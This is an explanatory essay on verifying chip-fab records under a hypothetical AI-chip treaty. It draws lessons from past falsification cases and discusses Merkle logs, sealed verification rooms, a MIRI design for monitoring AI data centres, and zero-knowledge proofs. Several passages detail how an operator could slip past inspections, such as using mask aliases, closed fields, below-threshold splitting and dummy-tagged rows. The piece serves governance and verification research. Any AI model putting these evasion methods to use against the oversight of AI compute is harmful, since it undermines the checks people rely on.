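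Outsiders found evidence against the shipped fuel's records within days. The Japanese buyer, Kansai Electric, had received the measurements, and anti-nuclear campaigners asked a professor at Osaka Prefectural University to examine them. In lot P824, 68 of the 200 pellets had measurements identical to those of the same-numbered pellets in the previous lot, according to *BNFL hit by claims that it faked tests on atom fuel* (Boggan, 1999).

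A rough calculation shows how unlikely 68 matches among 200 pairs would be by chance. Suppose the workers read diameters to the nearest thousandth of a millimetre, the pellets were spread evenly over ten such values, and the three readings on a pellet always agreed, which makes chance matches as likely as possible. Two unrelated pellets would then match one time in ten. About 20 of the 200 pairs would match, with a standard deviation of 4.2, so 68 matches would be more than eleven standard deviations above the average.

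BNFL defended the delivered fuel until mid-December. By then, according to the environmental news site edie, three lots in Japan had data sheets with too many similarities. A BNFL spokesman still denied that the data for the most recently discovered lot had been falsified, because they repeated less often than in the known cases. Kansai withdrew its application to use the fuel. The inspectorate told Japanese officials that four of the eight delivered fuel assemblies contained pellets with suspect data.

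### What the inspectorate's analysis missed

The inspectorate relied mainly on its own statistical analysis, which missed one falsified lot, P814. It explained that somebody had copied a large section of one spreadsheet to a different position in another, and that its method could not detect that kind of copying. Green Action, a Japanese group that campaigned against the fuel, quotes this explanation in its *Critique of NII Report on British Nuclear Fuels MOX Fuel Quality Control* (2000).

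Hashing whole sensor traces finds exact copies quickly, but it would fail here for the same reason, since a shifted block gives an unrelated hash. Inspectors could instead hash every overlapping run of, for example, 12 consecutive pellets. The inspectorate had data for 392 lots, or about 78,000 pellets, which makes about three billion pairs of starting points. If one pellet in ten matches by chance and neighbouring pellets vary independently, two runs of 12 match with a probability of 10^-12, so the chance of a false match anywhere in the set is about 0.3%. The invented fab's 2 million monthly traces, with 300 readings each, have about 600 million starting points. Runs of 20 readings would be long enough there, and a computer can easily sort that many hashes.

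Kansai Electric found a different kind of falsification by comparing two sets of measurements. The hand-checked pellets were supposed to be a random sample, so their diameters should have had roughly the same distribution as the laser readings for the whole lot. Kansai picked out 16 lots with especially large differences. In some, the sample was more spread out than the full lot, and in others it had peaks that the full lot lacked. According to Green Action, Kansai also reported that when a pellet measured outside the limits, workers turned it 90 degrees to find a reading that passed. A search for duplicates would not reveal this, because the workers had entered real measurements.

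The inspectorate judged the fuel safe because an automatic laser gauge had checked every pellet at three points along its length. In March 2000 it emerged that the gauge had taken all three readings within 2 millimetres of the middle of the 13-millimetre pellet. Kansai said that BNFL had agreed this with its customers in 1995, but the inspectorate had not known. Greenpeace's *Eight key issues* (2000) lists seven lots that passed the automatic check and then failed the hand check. Campaigners took this as evidence that badly shaped pellets had got through. The inspectorate replied that the two checks could differ for several reasons and maintained that the fuel was safe.

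The safety question was disputed, but the regulator had relied on accurate numbers without knowing where on the pellet they came from. Inspectors in a fab could make the same mistake with a sensor labeled "chamber pressure". They would need to see where the sensor is and check its reading against their own instrument.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, the inspectorate could not establish a motive. It blamed tedious work, a badly designed workplace and a data system that was easy to manipulate, all as part of a "systematic management failure". BNFL dismissed four or five workers, depending on the account, and its chief executive left. The workers apparently wanted to avoid a dull job, and their copies were crude enough for a colleague to notice, whereas an operator hiding a production run would take more care.

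An earlier warning came in 1995, when Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which supplied the fuel to Kansai, noticed during an inspection that the check was done by hand. BNFL replied that plutonium contamination prevented automation. According to Green Action, a German inspection body also reviewed the data on fuel sent to Germany and criticised nine deficiencies, but did not notice that two lots had copied density figures. Reviewers had looked at some of these records for years without comparing the numbers from different lots.

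### Drug tests with the log switched off

A drug company has to test samples of each batch before selling it. Many laboratories use liquid chromatography, in which an instrument separates a sample into its ingredients and charts the amount of each. A computer stores the chart along with an audit trail, an automatic log of who created, changed or deleted each result and when. The company owns the instrument, the computer and the log, much as a fab's operator owns its MES.

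From about 2013, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a series of warning letters to drug manufacturers, many of them in India and China, about tampering with test records. Staff had run unofficial trial tests and reported only the results that passed. In some laboratories, they had deleted failed results, switched off the audit trail, or set back the computer's clock so that a repeat test appeared to be the first.

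The investigators found much of this on the laboratory computers. The printed reports were consistent, so they searched the instruments' own files for unreported tests, including files that staff had kept in unofficial folders or deleted but not permanently erased. An instrument's sample count could also exceed the number the laboratory had reported. The evidence was still a company record, but it came from the original machine, not a copy prepared for visitors. In a fab, the equivalent would be to compare a lithography tool's running total of exposures with the exposures in the lot histories.

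Informants exposed other cases of falsification. Dinesh Thakur, a former manager at the Indian drugmaker Ranbaxy, told the FDA in 2005 that the company had invented test data. Even with his information, the case took until 2013, when Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to federal charges and the group paid $500 million.

The main American rule on electronic records, Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, dates from 1997. It requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails covering every entry that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change may not hide the earlier value, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record. FDA guidance from 2018 recommends that the administrators who can alter files and settings not be the people responsible for the records' contents.

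Annex 11 to the European Union's guide on good manufacturing practice covers computer systems. The 2011 version tells companies to consider, based on risk, whether their systems should keep an audit trail, which is a log of relevant changes and deletions. Companies have to document the reason for each such change and review their audit trails regularly. A stricter draft, which the European Commission published in July 2025, would require audit trails to stay switched on and locked.

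These rules work less well when management itself orders the cheating, but regulators do not have to prove what a disabled log concealed. The FDA can treat a drug as adulterated because the company broke the manufacturing rules, even if every tablet is sound, and can stop imports from the plant. Under a 2012 law, it can do the same when a company delays or refuses an inspection. A treaty that counted a refusal to cooperate as a violation could also count switching off the MES audit trail as one, because it might be impossible to prove that 20 lots went missing while the trail was off.

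### The Samsung yield reports

The record that chip fab staff are most likely to be tempted to falsify is the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In February 2022, TechPowerUp's *Samsung Employees Being Investigated for "Fabricating" Yields* relayed trade-press reports that current and former Samsung employees had falsified yields for the company's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre processes to get the processes approved for commercial production. The yields reportedly came under suspicion because they were lower than expected after approval. Samsung was reportedly investigating the division that includes its foundry and auditing whether money meant for improving yields had been properly spent. The company played the matter down.

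These were allegations. SemiAnalysis' *Samsung Electronics Cultural Issues Are Causing Disasters In Samsung Foundry* repeats Korean media claims that the foundry had lied about yields to customers and even to Samsung's chairman. SemiAnalysis, which publishes research on the chip industry, finds the reports credible because so many Korean outlets carried them, but warns that some details are unverified. Neither account names a culprit or gives the inquiry's result.

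Yield also depends on which test a die must pass. SemiAnalysis distinguishes dies that do not function from dies that function but miss their targets for speed or power. Rumours put the yield of one Samsung phone processor as low as 20%, which SemiAnalysis doubted. Another source told it that about 80% of dies met the speed and power targets after Samsung had relaxed them. If 90 of a wafer's 100 dies function, 75 reach a reduced speed and 30 reach the planned speed, an engineer could truthfully report a yield of 90%, 75% or 30%. An agreement that required operators to report yields would have to specify which test to use.

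Samsung's staff allegedly overstated their yields, but an operator cheating on a treaty would want to understate them. Suppose again that an agreement permits the invented fab 30 lots of an AI chip a month, or 45,000 dies. If half the dies work, the fab produces 22,500 good chips. By reporting a yield of 40%, it could declare only 18,000 and keep the other 4,500 each month. It would not need to start any undeclared wafers, so its lot histories, mask records and tool hours would all be true.

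Customers can expose a false yield by counting the chips they receive. According to SemiAnalysis, Qualcomm and Nvidia had negotiated to pay Samsung for each working die instead of each wafer, which would have given them a reason to count. The buyer of the 4,500 hidden chips would not complain, but inspectors could ask the operator for its rejects and count them, since it would have declared 27,000 failed dies and have only 22,500. Re-testing a random sample would prevent the operator from making up the difference with rejects from another product.

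### North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992, North Korea made its first declaration of nuclear material under its agreement with the IAEA, which had no earlier inspections to compare the declaration with. The state ran the plant that separated plutonium from used reactor fuel, and it wrote all the plant's records. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990.

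Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces inside the plant for traces of dust. Plutonium contains an isotope, plutonium-241, that decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the separation took place. If R is the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241,

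t = ln(1 + R) / 0.0485 years.

The formula ignores the americium's own decay, which is very slow. A ratio of 0.05 gives an age of one year, 0.10 gives two years and 0.16 gives about three. Material from a single operation should all have the same age, but the samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The composition of the waste also did not match that of the plutonium it had supposedly come from.

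The IAEA had therefore used physical evidence to show within a year that the declaration was wrong, without access to accurate records. It did not find out how much plutonium was missing. American satellite images had drawn attention to two sites where the IAEA suspected that North Korea had hidden waste, and in February 1993 it asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel without letting inspectors establish where in the core each rod had been, which destroyed the best remaining evidence of the reactor's history.

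Wafers retain the layers that each production step added, though they contain nothing like the americium that shows when plutonium was separated. An inspector could take a half-built wafer from a carrier and compare its film thicknesses and pattern with the measurements in the lot history. This would reveal an AI chip recorded as a different product. North Korea's refusal of special inspections in 1993 also suggests that a treaty should settle in advance what happens after a mismatch. A fab operator could scrap the other hidden lots within hours.

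### Iraq's growth media

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to declare and give up its biological weapons. Iraq said it had none, and later admitted only to some defensive research. The UN inspectors found no weapons and had few records they could use to challenge Iraq's account.

The inspectors turned to the companies that had sold Iraq its supplies. Bacteria grow in nutrient powders called growth media, which hospitals use in small amounts to diagnose infections. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 40 tonnes in 1988, while its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. The powder had arrived in large drums, although hospital laboratories normally buy small containers because it spoils after opening. Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes, and claimed that much of it had gone to regional hospitals and been lost in the riots after the war.

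Under pressure over these sales records, Iraq admitted in July 1995, more than four years after its first false declaration, that it had produced biological agents for offensive use. It still denied having put them into weapons. In August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, which forced Iraq to admit that it had.

Suppliers' records worked so well because the quantity was implausible for the stated purpose. Blank wafer purchases would give a much weaker signal. The hypothetical fab's 500 hidden wafers a month are only 1% of what it buys, and maintenance or test wafers could account for them.

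High-bandwidth memory is a closer parallel to Iraq's growth media. A chip like the H100 needs five stacks of it, so 15,000 hidden chips a month would need 75,000 stacks. Smartphones do not use it. If an agreement permitted the 30 declared lots, their 22,500 working chips would need 112,500 stacks, and the hidden chips would raise that demand by 67%. Three companies, two in South Korea and one in the United States, have made almost all of this memory, so inspectors could compare their sales with declared chip output. The comparison would fail if a state made its own memory, just as Iraq would have been harder to catch if it had made its own growth media.

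### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a die made by TSMC inside the Ascend 910B, an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei. American export rules had stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei in September 2020. TSMC said it had made nothing for Huawei since then and informed the U.S. Commerce Department.

Press reports traced the die to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The Commerce Department added it to its trade blacklist in January 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later reported, citing government sources, that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies.

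Even at 60 good dies a wafer, two million dies need over 33,000 wafers, or more than 1,300 lots. At 20 lots a month, the operator of the hypothetical fab would take over five years to hide that many. Public accounts give no sign that TSMC's production records were false or that its software tracked anything other than real lots going through real steps with the correct masks. The misleading entry was the customer's name, which a tamper-evident log could not have corrected because fab tools don't measure it.

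The evidence came from Huawei's processor, which was on sale by 2023, so at least a year probably passed before a laboratory opened one and published the result. Inspectors could not count on such evidence of a hidden run, because its chips would never reach the open market.

The new chip's masks gave TSMC one piece of evidence much earlier. TSMC had made Huawei's original Ascend 910 before the ban, so it could in principle have compared the two layouts, though a redesigned chip might not have matched closely enough to raise an alarm. It could more simply have asked why a small designer needed so many large AI dies.

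In January 2025, the United States responded by no longer relying on the customer's word. A new Commerce Department rule requires a foundry to presume that a chip made on an advanced process is a restricted AI chip. The presumption no longer applies if, for example, an approved designer vouches for the chip or an approved packaging company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The H100 has 80 billion, while Apple's A17 Pro, a leading phone chip of 2023, has 19 billion.

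A treaty could use the same presumption against cover products, counting every large die as an AI chip until the operator proved otherwise. An operator might respond by splitting the design into smaller dies and joining them in packaging. The American rule accounts for this by adding up the transistors in the finished package, but an inspector inside the fab would see only the separate dies.

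## Checking records without revealing process secrets

Kansai Electric could search BNFL's measurements for copied data because BNFL had sent it the numbers. A chip fab would be far less willing to send its records to inspectors, some of whom might work for a government with competing fabs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a verification scheme can suit low-sensitivity data, such as total road traffic, but be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. A fab's records contain both low-sensitivity and highly sensitive data, often in the same row.

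### Which fields are secret and which inspectors need

| Field | What it could tell a competitor | What inspectors would use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe settings | How to carry out the step | Checking that the step took a plausible time |
| Sensor traces | Much of the recipe | Finding copied or invented data |
| Yields and wafer-test results | How well the process works and what a chip costs | Counting good chips |
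| Customer names | Who is buying, and how much | Checking that a product has a real buyer |
| Lot identity | Little | Following a lot, and matching a carrier to its record |
| Tool and times | Capacity and bottlenecks, in bulk | Matching a tool's busy time to its lots |
| Wafer counts | Output, in bulk | Balancing wafers in against wafers out |
| Photomask identity | Little, if it is only a code | Counting exposures for each chip |

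Fabs guard recipes and traces even from their suppliers. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Zero-Trust Data Sharing Architectures Redefining Chip Manufacturing*, Aftkhar Aslam of the data-software company yieldWerx says that even the most powerful toolmakers get little or no information from fabs, especially if they make deposition or etching tools. Companies may also be legally barred from sharing customer data, according to Hasler (2022), who describes a project on computing with private chip-production data. Companies usually handle confidentiality with non-disclosure agreements or a third party that both sides trust. Neither would reassure a state that suspected the inspectors of spying.

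Inspectors could do most of the reconciliation tests with lot identity, tool, times, wafer counts and mask identity. These fields are less secret than recipes, but two million rows of them would show a rival how many wafers the fab can make and which tools limit its output.

### Seagate's stripped records

Seagate removed product, recipe and yield details from its records before Rahman and colleagues analysed them. The remaining fields were enough to score bottlenecks, and the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the time each step added to lots held back for testing. So step names and times can support a detailed analysis of a fab without any recipe.

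The study of Seagate's records is weaker evidence for inspection than it seems, because nobody had tried to hide anything in the 22 lots and the researchers were not looking for false records. Seagate had also removed the product names, which an operator would falsify if it were using a cover product to hide what it made. Only 27.5% of the rows named a tool, so one standard measure of tool performance could not distinguish between steps, and an inspector could not have matched a tool's busy time to its lots.

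The stripping also did not hide everything. Seagate replaced step names with codes such as STEP_EYJU, but the published paper identifies this one as magnetic domain analysis, which reveals what sort of device the line makes. The paper also identifies the step where halving the waiting time would speed up production most, by 7.2%. Seagate still does not allow the data to be shared publicly.

Seagate published disguised sensor data for a 2021 competition, described in *IEEE BigData 2021 Cup* (Petrov, Huang and colleagues, 2021). The data covered 92 weeks at factories in Minnesota and Ireland. Seagate rescaled every sensor's readings to run from 0 to 1, turned six descriptive fields into 727 yes-or-no columns and shuffled the columns. The best of three baseline programs for predicting which wafers would fail inspection scored 0.685, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Petrov and colleagues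 give no score for undisguised data, so it is unclear whether the disguise made the task harder.

Some tests for invented numbers would still work on rescaled data. Copied traces would still match, and the autocorrelation of a series would not change. The last-digit test would not work, and inspectors could not compare a reading with one from their own thermometer. Seagate's other changes interfered more with the tests. It condensed most series to two time steps and filled gaps by copying neighbouring values, which a search for copies would flag.

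### Fingerprints only, with records opened on challenge

In the least revealing arrangement, the operator keeps the records and sends witnesses only the root of its log every hour. Inspectors then choose which records to open, such as those for the lot in a carrier they have just picked on the factory floor, or one lithography tool's records for one day. The operator hands over those records in full, with proof that they were in the log.

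Opening the records for a single day can be an effective check. The invented fab's 27 lithography tools work 810 tool-days in a 30-day month. If the operator spreads its 1,400 hidden passes evenly, each tool-day has 1.7 on average, and a tool-day chosen at random has about an 82% chance of including at least one. Inspectors with a sealed recorder on the tool would then see an exposure that matches no lot. The operator could respond by putting all the hidden passes on one tool, which has room for them. A random tool-day would then have only a 1 in 27 chance of being on that tool. Inspectors should therefore open the same day for all 27 tools, which would reveal about 4,700 passes, or 3% of the month's total.

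Inspectors mostly lose the ability to test totals, because counting a mask's exposures over a month would require opening every record that mentions the mask. An operator could use declared AI chip masks for extra lots, log those lots under another mask number, and hope that inspectors didn't open the records that would reveal it. The operator would also object, with some justification, that each opened record reveals a customer's name and a recipe along with the times.

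### Separate fingerprints for each field

If the operator hashes each field separately, it can open some fields of a record without opening the rest. Software hashes each field together with its own random string, then hashes the list of field hashes to make the record's entry in the Merkle tree. To open the tool and the time but not the recipe, the operator sends the tool, the time and their random strings, and only the hash of the recipe. The inspector recomputes the record's hash and checks it against the root.

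As with TSMC's identity numbers, the random strings stop a rival from guessing a hidden value. Without them, guessing would be easy if a fab has only a few thousand recipe names.

Suppose the operator opens six of the 12 fields in each lot-step record. The opened values, their 16-byte strings and the hashes of the closed fields come to about 400 bytes a record, or 800 megabytes a month. Inspectors could then check the whole fab by balancing wafer counts, matching tool times and looking for wafers recorded in two places at once. They could also count exposures per mask without learning the real mask numbers if the operator replaced each number with a permanent alias.

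An operator could use aliases to hide production. If it also used the masks for its 30 permitted lots to make 20 hidden lots, it could give each mask two aliases, one showing the 45,000 exposures for the permitted lots and the other showing the remaining 30,000 as if they were for a smartphone chip. Inspectors could catch this by picking masks at random from the fab's storage and asking for every alias each mask had ever had, but they would need a log from the lithography tool itself to check the operator's answer.

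Closed fields are even more useful to an operator that wants to cheat. If wafer-test results were closed, the operator could understate its yield and keep the surplus chips. It could also run a hidden lot without a second set of records by typing the true product name into a closed comment field, where its engineers could read it. An agreement would have to fix the list of fields and give inspectors some way to examine the closed ones.

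### A sealed room at the fab

Inspectors could check closed fields without seeing them by writing a program that reads everything and releases only an agreed answer. Nuclear researchers have built devices that work this way, including CIVET and TRIS. Both analyse radiation from a warhead, which could reveal its design, but show the inspector only whether the object passed.

A plain pass or fail would not work for a fab, because at Seagate's 4% error rate the invented fab would have 80,000 innocent mismatches a month and fail every time. A better output would be the number of masks for which most exposures match no lot. This number should be zero if the operator is honest, and about 70 if the operator has deleted the hidden lots but not their mask movements.

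The program could also check for cover products by counting the chips on each wafer map and reporting how many products outside the declared AI list have fewer than 100 chips per wafer. This number would reveal almost nothing about any customer. To evade the check, the operator would have to falsify the wafer maps or split the AI chip into smaller dies.

An inspector who could ask any question could extract a secret from yes-or-no answers. Ten answers are enough to identify one furnace temperature among 1,024 possible settings. The operator would therefore want to approve every program and limit the number of runs. But an operator that has read a program knows its thresholds. If the program reported only masks with at least 15 unmatched exposures in a month, the operator could spread its hidden lots over several sets of masks and keep each mask below 15.

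### The MIRI design for AI data centres

The sealed room also needs a computer that both sides trust, which may not exist. Naci Cankaya of MIRI, who also proposed the published fingerprint of TSMC's chip records, tries to do without one in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft. The design monitors what AI data centres compute and separates the equipment that records evidence from the equipment that evaluates it.

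1. Network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers, hash it, and send inspectors only the hashes. A glass splitter in the cable gives the operator the same signal, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
2. The operator stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of hashes contains.
3. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random and send their choice along a one-way link into a sealed environment in the data centre. The operator supplies the matching traffic.
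4. At least three computers with different hardware and software check the traffic against the hashes and the manifest. The operator trusts one computer, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the last. They rerun the AI computation and look for forbidden uses.
5. A verdict leaves only if the computers agree. The operator's equipment retransmits it to remove any message hidden in the timing or the light, and the inspectors' equipment checks that the verdict is unchanged.

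If the operator cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the challenge. If the computers disagree, nothing is released and both sides investigate. A rigged computer could still leak one bit by disagreeing on purpose, so Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on disagreements.

If 1% of the evidence is false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false item, however large the archive is. This assumes that a check always recognises a false item.

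Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya published the draft partly so that experts could find its mistakes. Splitters and taps are ordinary commercial products, but the sealed environment is the least proven part.

### What would carry over to a fab

A fab could adopt the recording half almost unchanged. A sealed recorder on a lithography tool's data link would serve as the network tap, and the glass splitter would address an operator's concern that the recorder was sending recipes abroad. Inspectors could also keep the rule that a missing record counts as a failure, once they had measured how often honest fabs lose records.

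Checking the fab's records also takes less computing. Cankaya needs sampling because rerunning AI computations takes a lot of computing power, but a month of the invented fab's lot histories is only 430 megabytes. The computers in the sealed room could check every row, and inspectors could sample only sensor traces and wafers on the floor. If the operator stored the evidence, inspectors could also recheck it later with better software, so a cheat would have to guess what future programs would look for.

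Records are harder to verify in a fab than in a data centre. In a data centre, the computers can rerun a recorded calculation from the same inputs and compare the results. Nobody can rerun an exposure from its log entry, so the sealed room could establish only that a fab's records agree with one another. To find out whether they are true, inspectors would have to measure a wafer. The perimeter is also weaker in a fab. Cankaya assumes that servers can communicate with the outside only through a monitored link, but a technician can carry a batch of wafers to an offline tool by hand without sending any message.

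### Zero-knowledge proofs

The MIRI design's fallback, zero-knowledge proofs, would remove the sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that an answer follows from data it has committed to, without revealing the data. *PoneglyphDB* (2024) produces such proofs for SQL, the standard language for querying databases. An inspector could ask how many exposures in March match no lot and receive the number with a proof that it follows from the committed records.

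One building block suits fabs well, because it shows that two hidden lists contain the same entries in any order. Suppose the lot history and the mask log each list three exposures, which software has turned into numbers. One list is 3, 8, 8 and the other is 8, 3, 8. After the operator has committed to both lists, the proof system chooses a random number, such as 2, adds it to every entry and sums the reciprocals:

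1/5 + 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.4 for both lists.

If the mask log were 8, 3, 6, its sum would be 1/10 + 1/5 + 1/8 = 0.425. The operator can't invent entries that make the sums agree, because it doesn't know the random number when it commits to them. Real systems use a very large range of random numbers and arithmetic modulo a prime. The inspector learns only that the sums match.

Times are harder to compare because two systems rarely log an event at the same instant. The proof has to show that the two times are within, for example, a minute of each other, which takes a lot of computation. The software splits each number into 8-bit pieces and looks up each piece in a table.

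The computation these proofs require has fallen quickly. *VerfGraph* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proved answers to queries over tables of 240,000 rows from a standard test database that imitates a social network. On a server with 24 virtual processors, each proof took between 1.3 and 9.9 seconds and up to 7.4 gibibytes of memory. The proofs were 532 to 759 kibibytes, and checking one took less than 30 milliseconds. On the more complex queries, the system was 34 to 60 times faster than its predecessor, described in *Zero-Knowledge Verifiable Graph Query Evaluation via Expansion-Centric Operator Decomposition* (2025).

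Proving time and memory grow roughly in proportion to the number of rows. The invented fab's 2 million monthly lot-steps would therefore take between about 10 and 80 seconds per question, and all 116 million monthly entries would take between 10 and 80 minutes. The hardest questions about all the entries would need about 3.5 tebibytes of memory, so the operator would have to prove them in parts. Graphics chips might speed up proving. *ZKProphet* (2025) reports speeds up to about 200 times those of ordinary processors, though for a different kind of proof.

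On these figures, zero-knowledge proofs look more practical in a fab than in an AI data centre because they would need less computation. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on a powerful graphics chip to prove one pass of text through a medium-sized language model. But the fab figures are extrapolations, and queries that join several large tables with tolerances on the times could need more computation. Nobody appears to have published a test of these proofs on fab records.

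The operator also has to commit to the data in a special mathematical form. If it made that commitment itself, it could use different data from the data behind the ordinary Merkle root. The sealed recorder would have to make both the commitment and the root, or the operator would have to prove that they match. Ma and colleagues took at most 0.6 seconds to commit to the tables for one query, so the extra work should be manageable.

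The proofs reveal the question, the answer, the types of field and the maximum table sizes. Ma and colleagues conceal how many rows a step produces by adding dummy rows marked by a private tag. If an operator padded its log in the same way, it could tag the rows of a lot it wanted to hide as dummies from the start, and every later proof would omit them and still be valid.

### Reading everything on site

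Inspectors could run all the tests if they could read every field in the records at the fab. The table shows how much of this testing would still be possible under the more private arrangements.

| Test | Opened on challenge | Separate fields | Sealed room | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier on the floor against the log | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wafer and tool-time balances | For opened days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
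| Exposures per mask | If inspectors open every record for the mask | Yes, with aliases | Yes | Yes |
| Lot against its route | For opened lots | If step and layer are open | Yes | Probably, but undemonstrated |
| Copied sensor traces | For opened traces | No | Yes | Probably too costly |
| Reported yield against wafer maps | For opened lots | No | Yes | Yes |

If inspectors can read the full records, no fields are hidden from them, but the operator still controls the screen. Two million rows a month are too many to read by eye, so inspectors would need software. If they ran their own on the operator's data, the operator would want to inspect it first. If they used the operator's search tools, the operator could alter a query to skip the lots it wanted to hide.

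The operator could also limit what inspectors see by claiming to protect secrets. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers, provided it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. A fab operator with the same right could log off the one terminal that showed the true product name. The operator would have less excuse to do so if the agreement provided a sealed room where a program could read that terminal's data without showing it to anyone.
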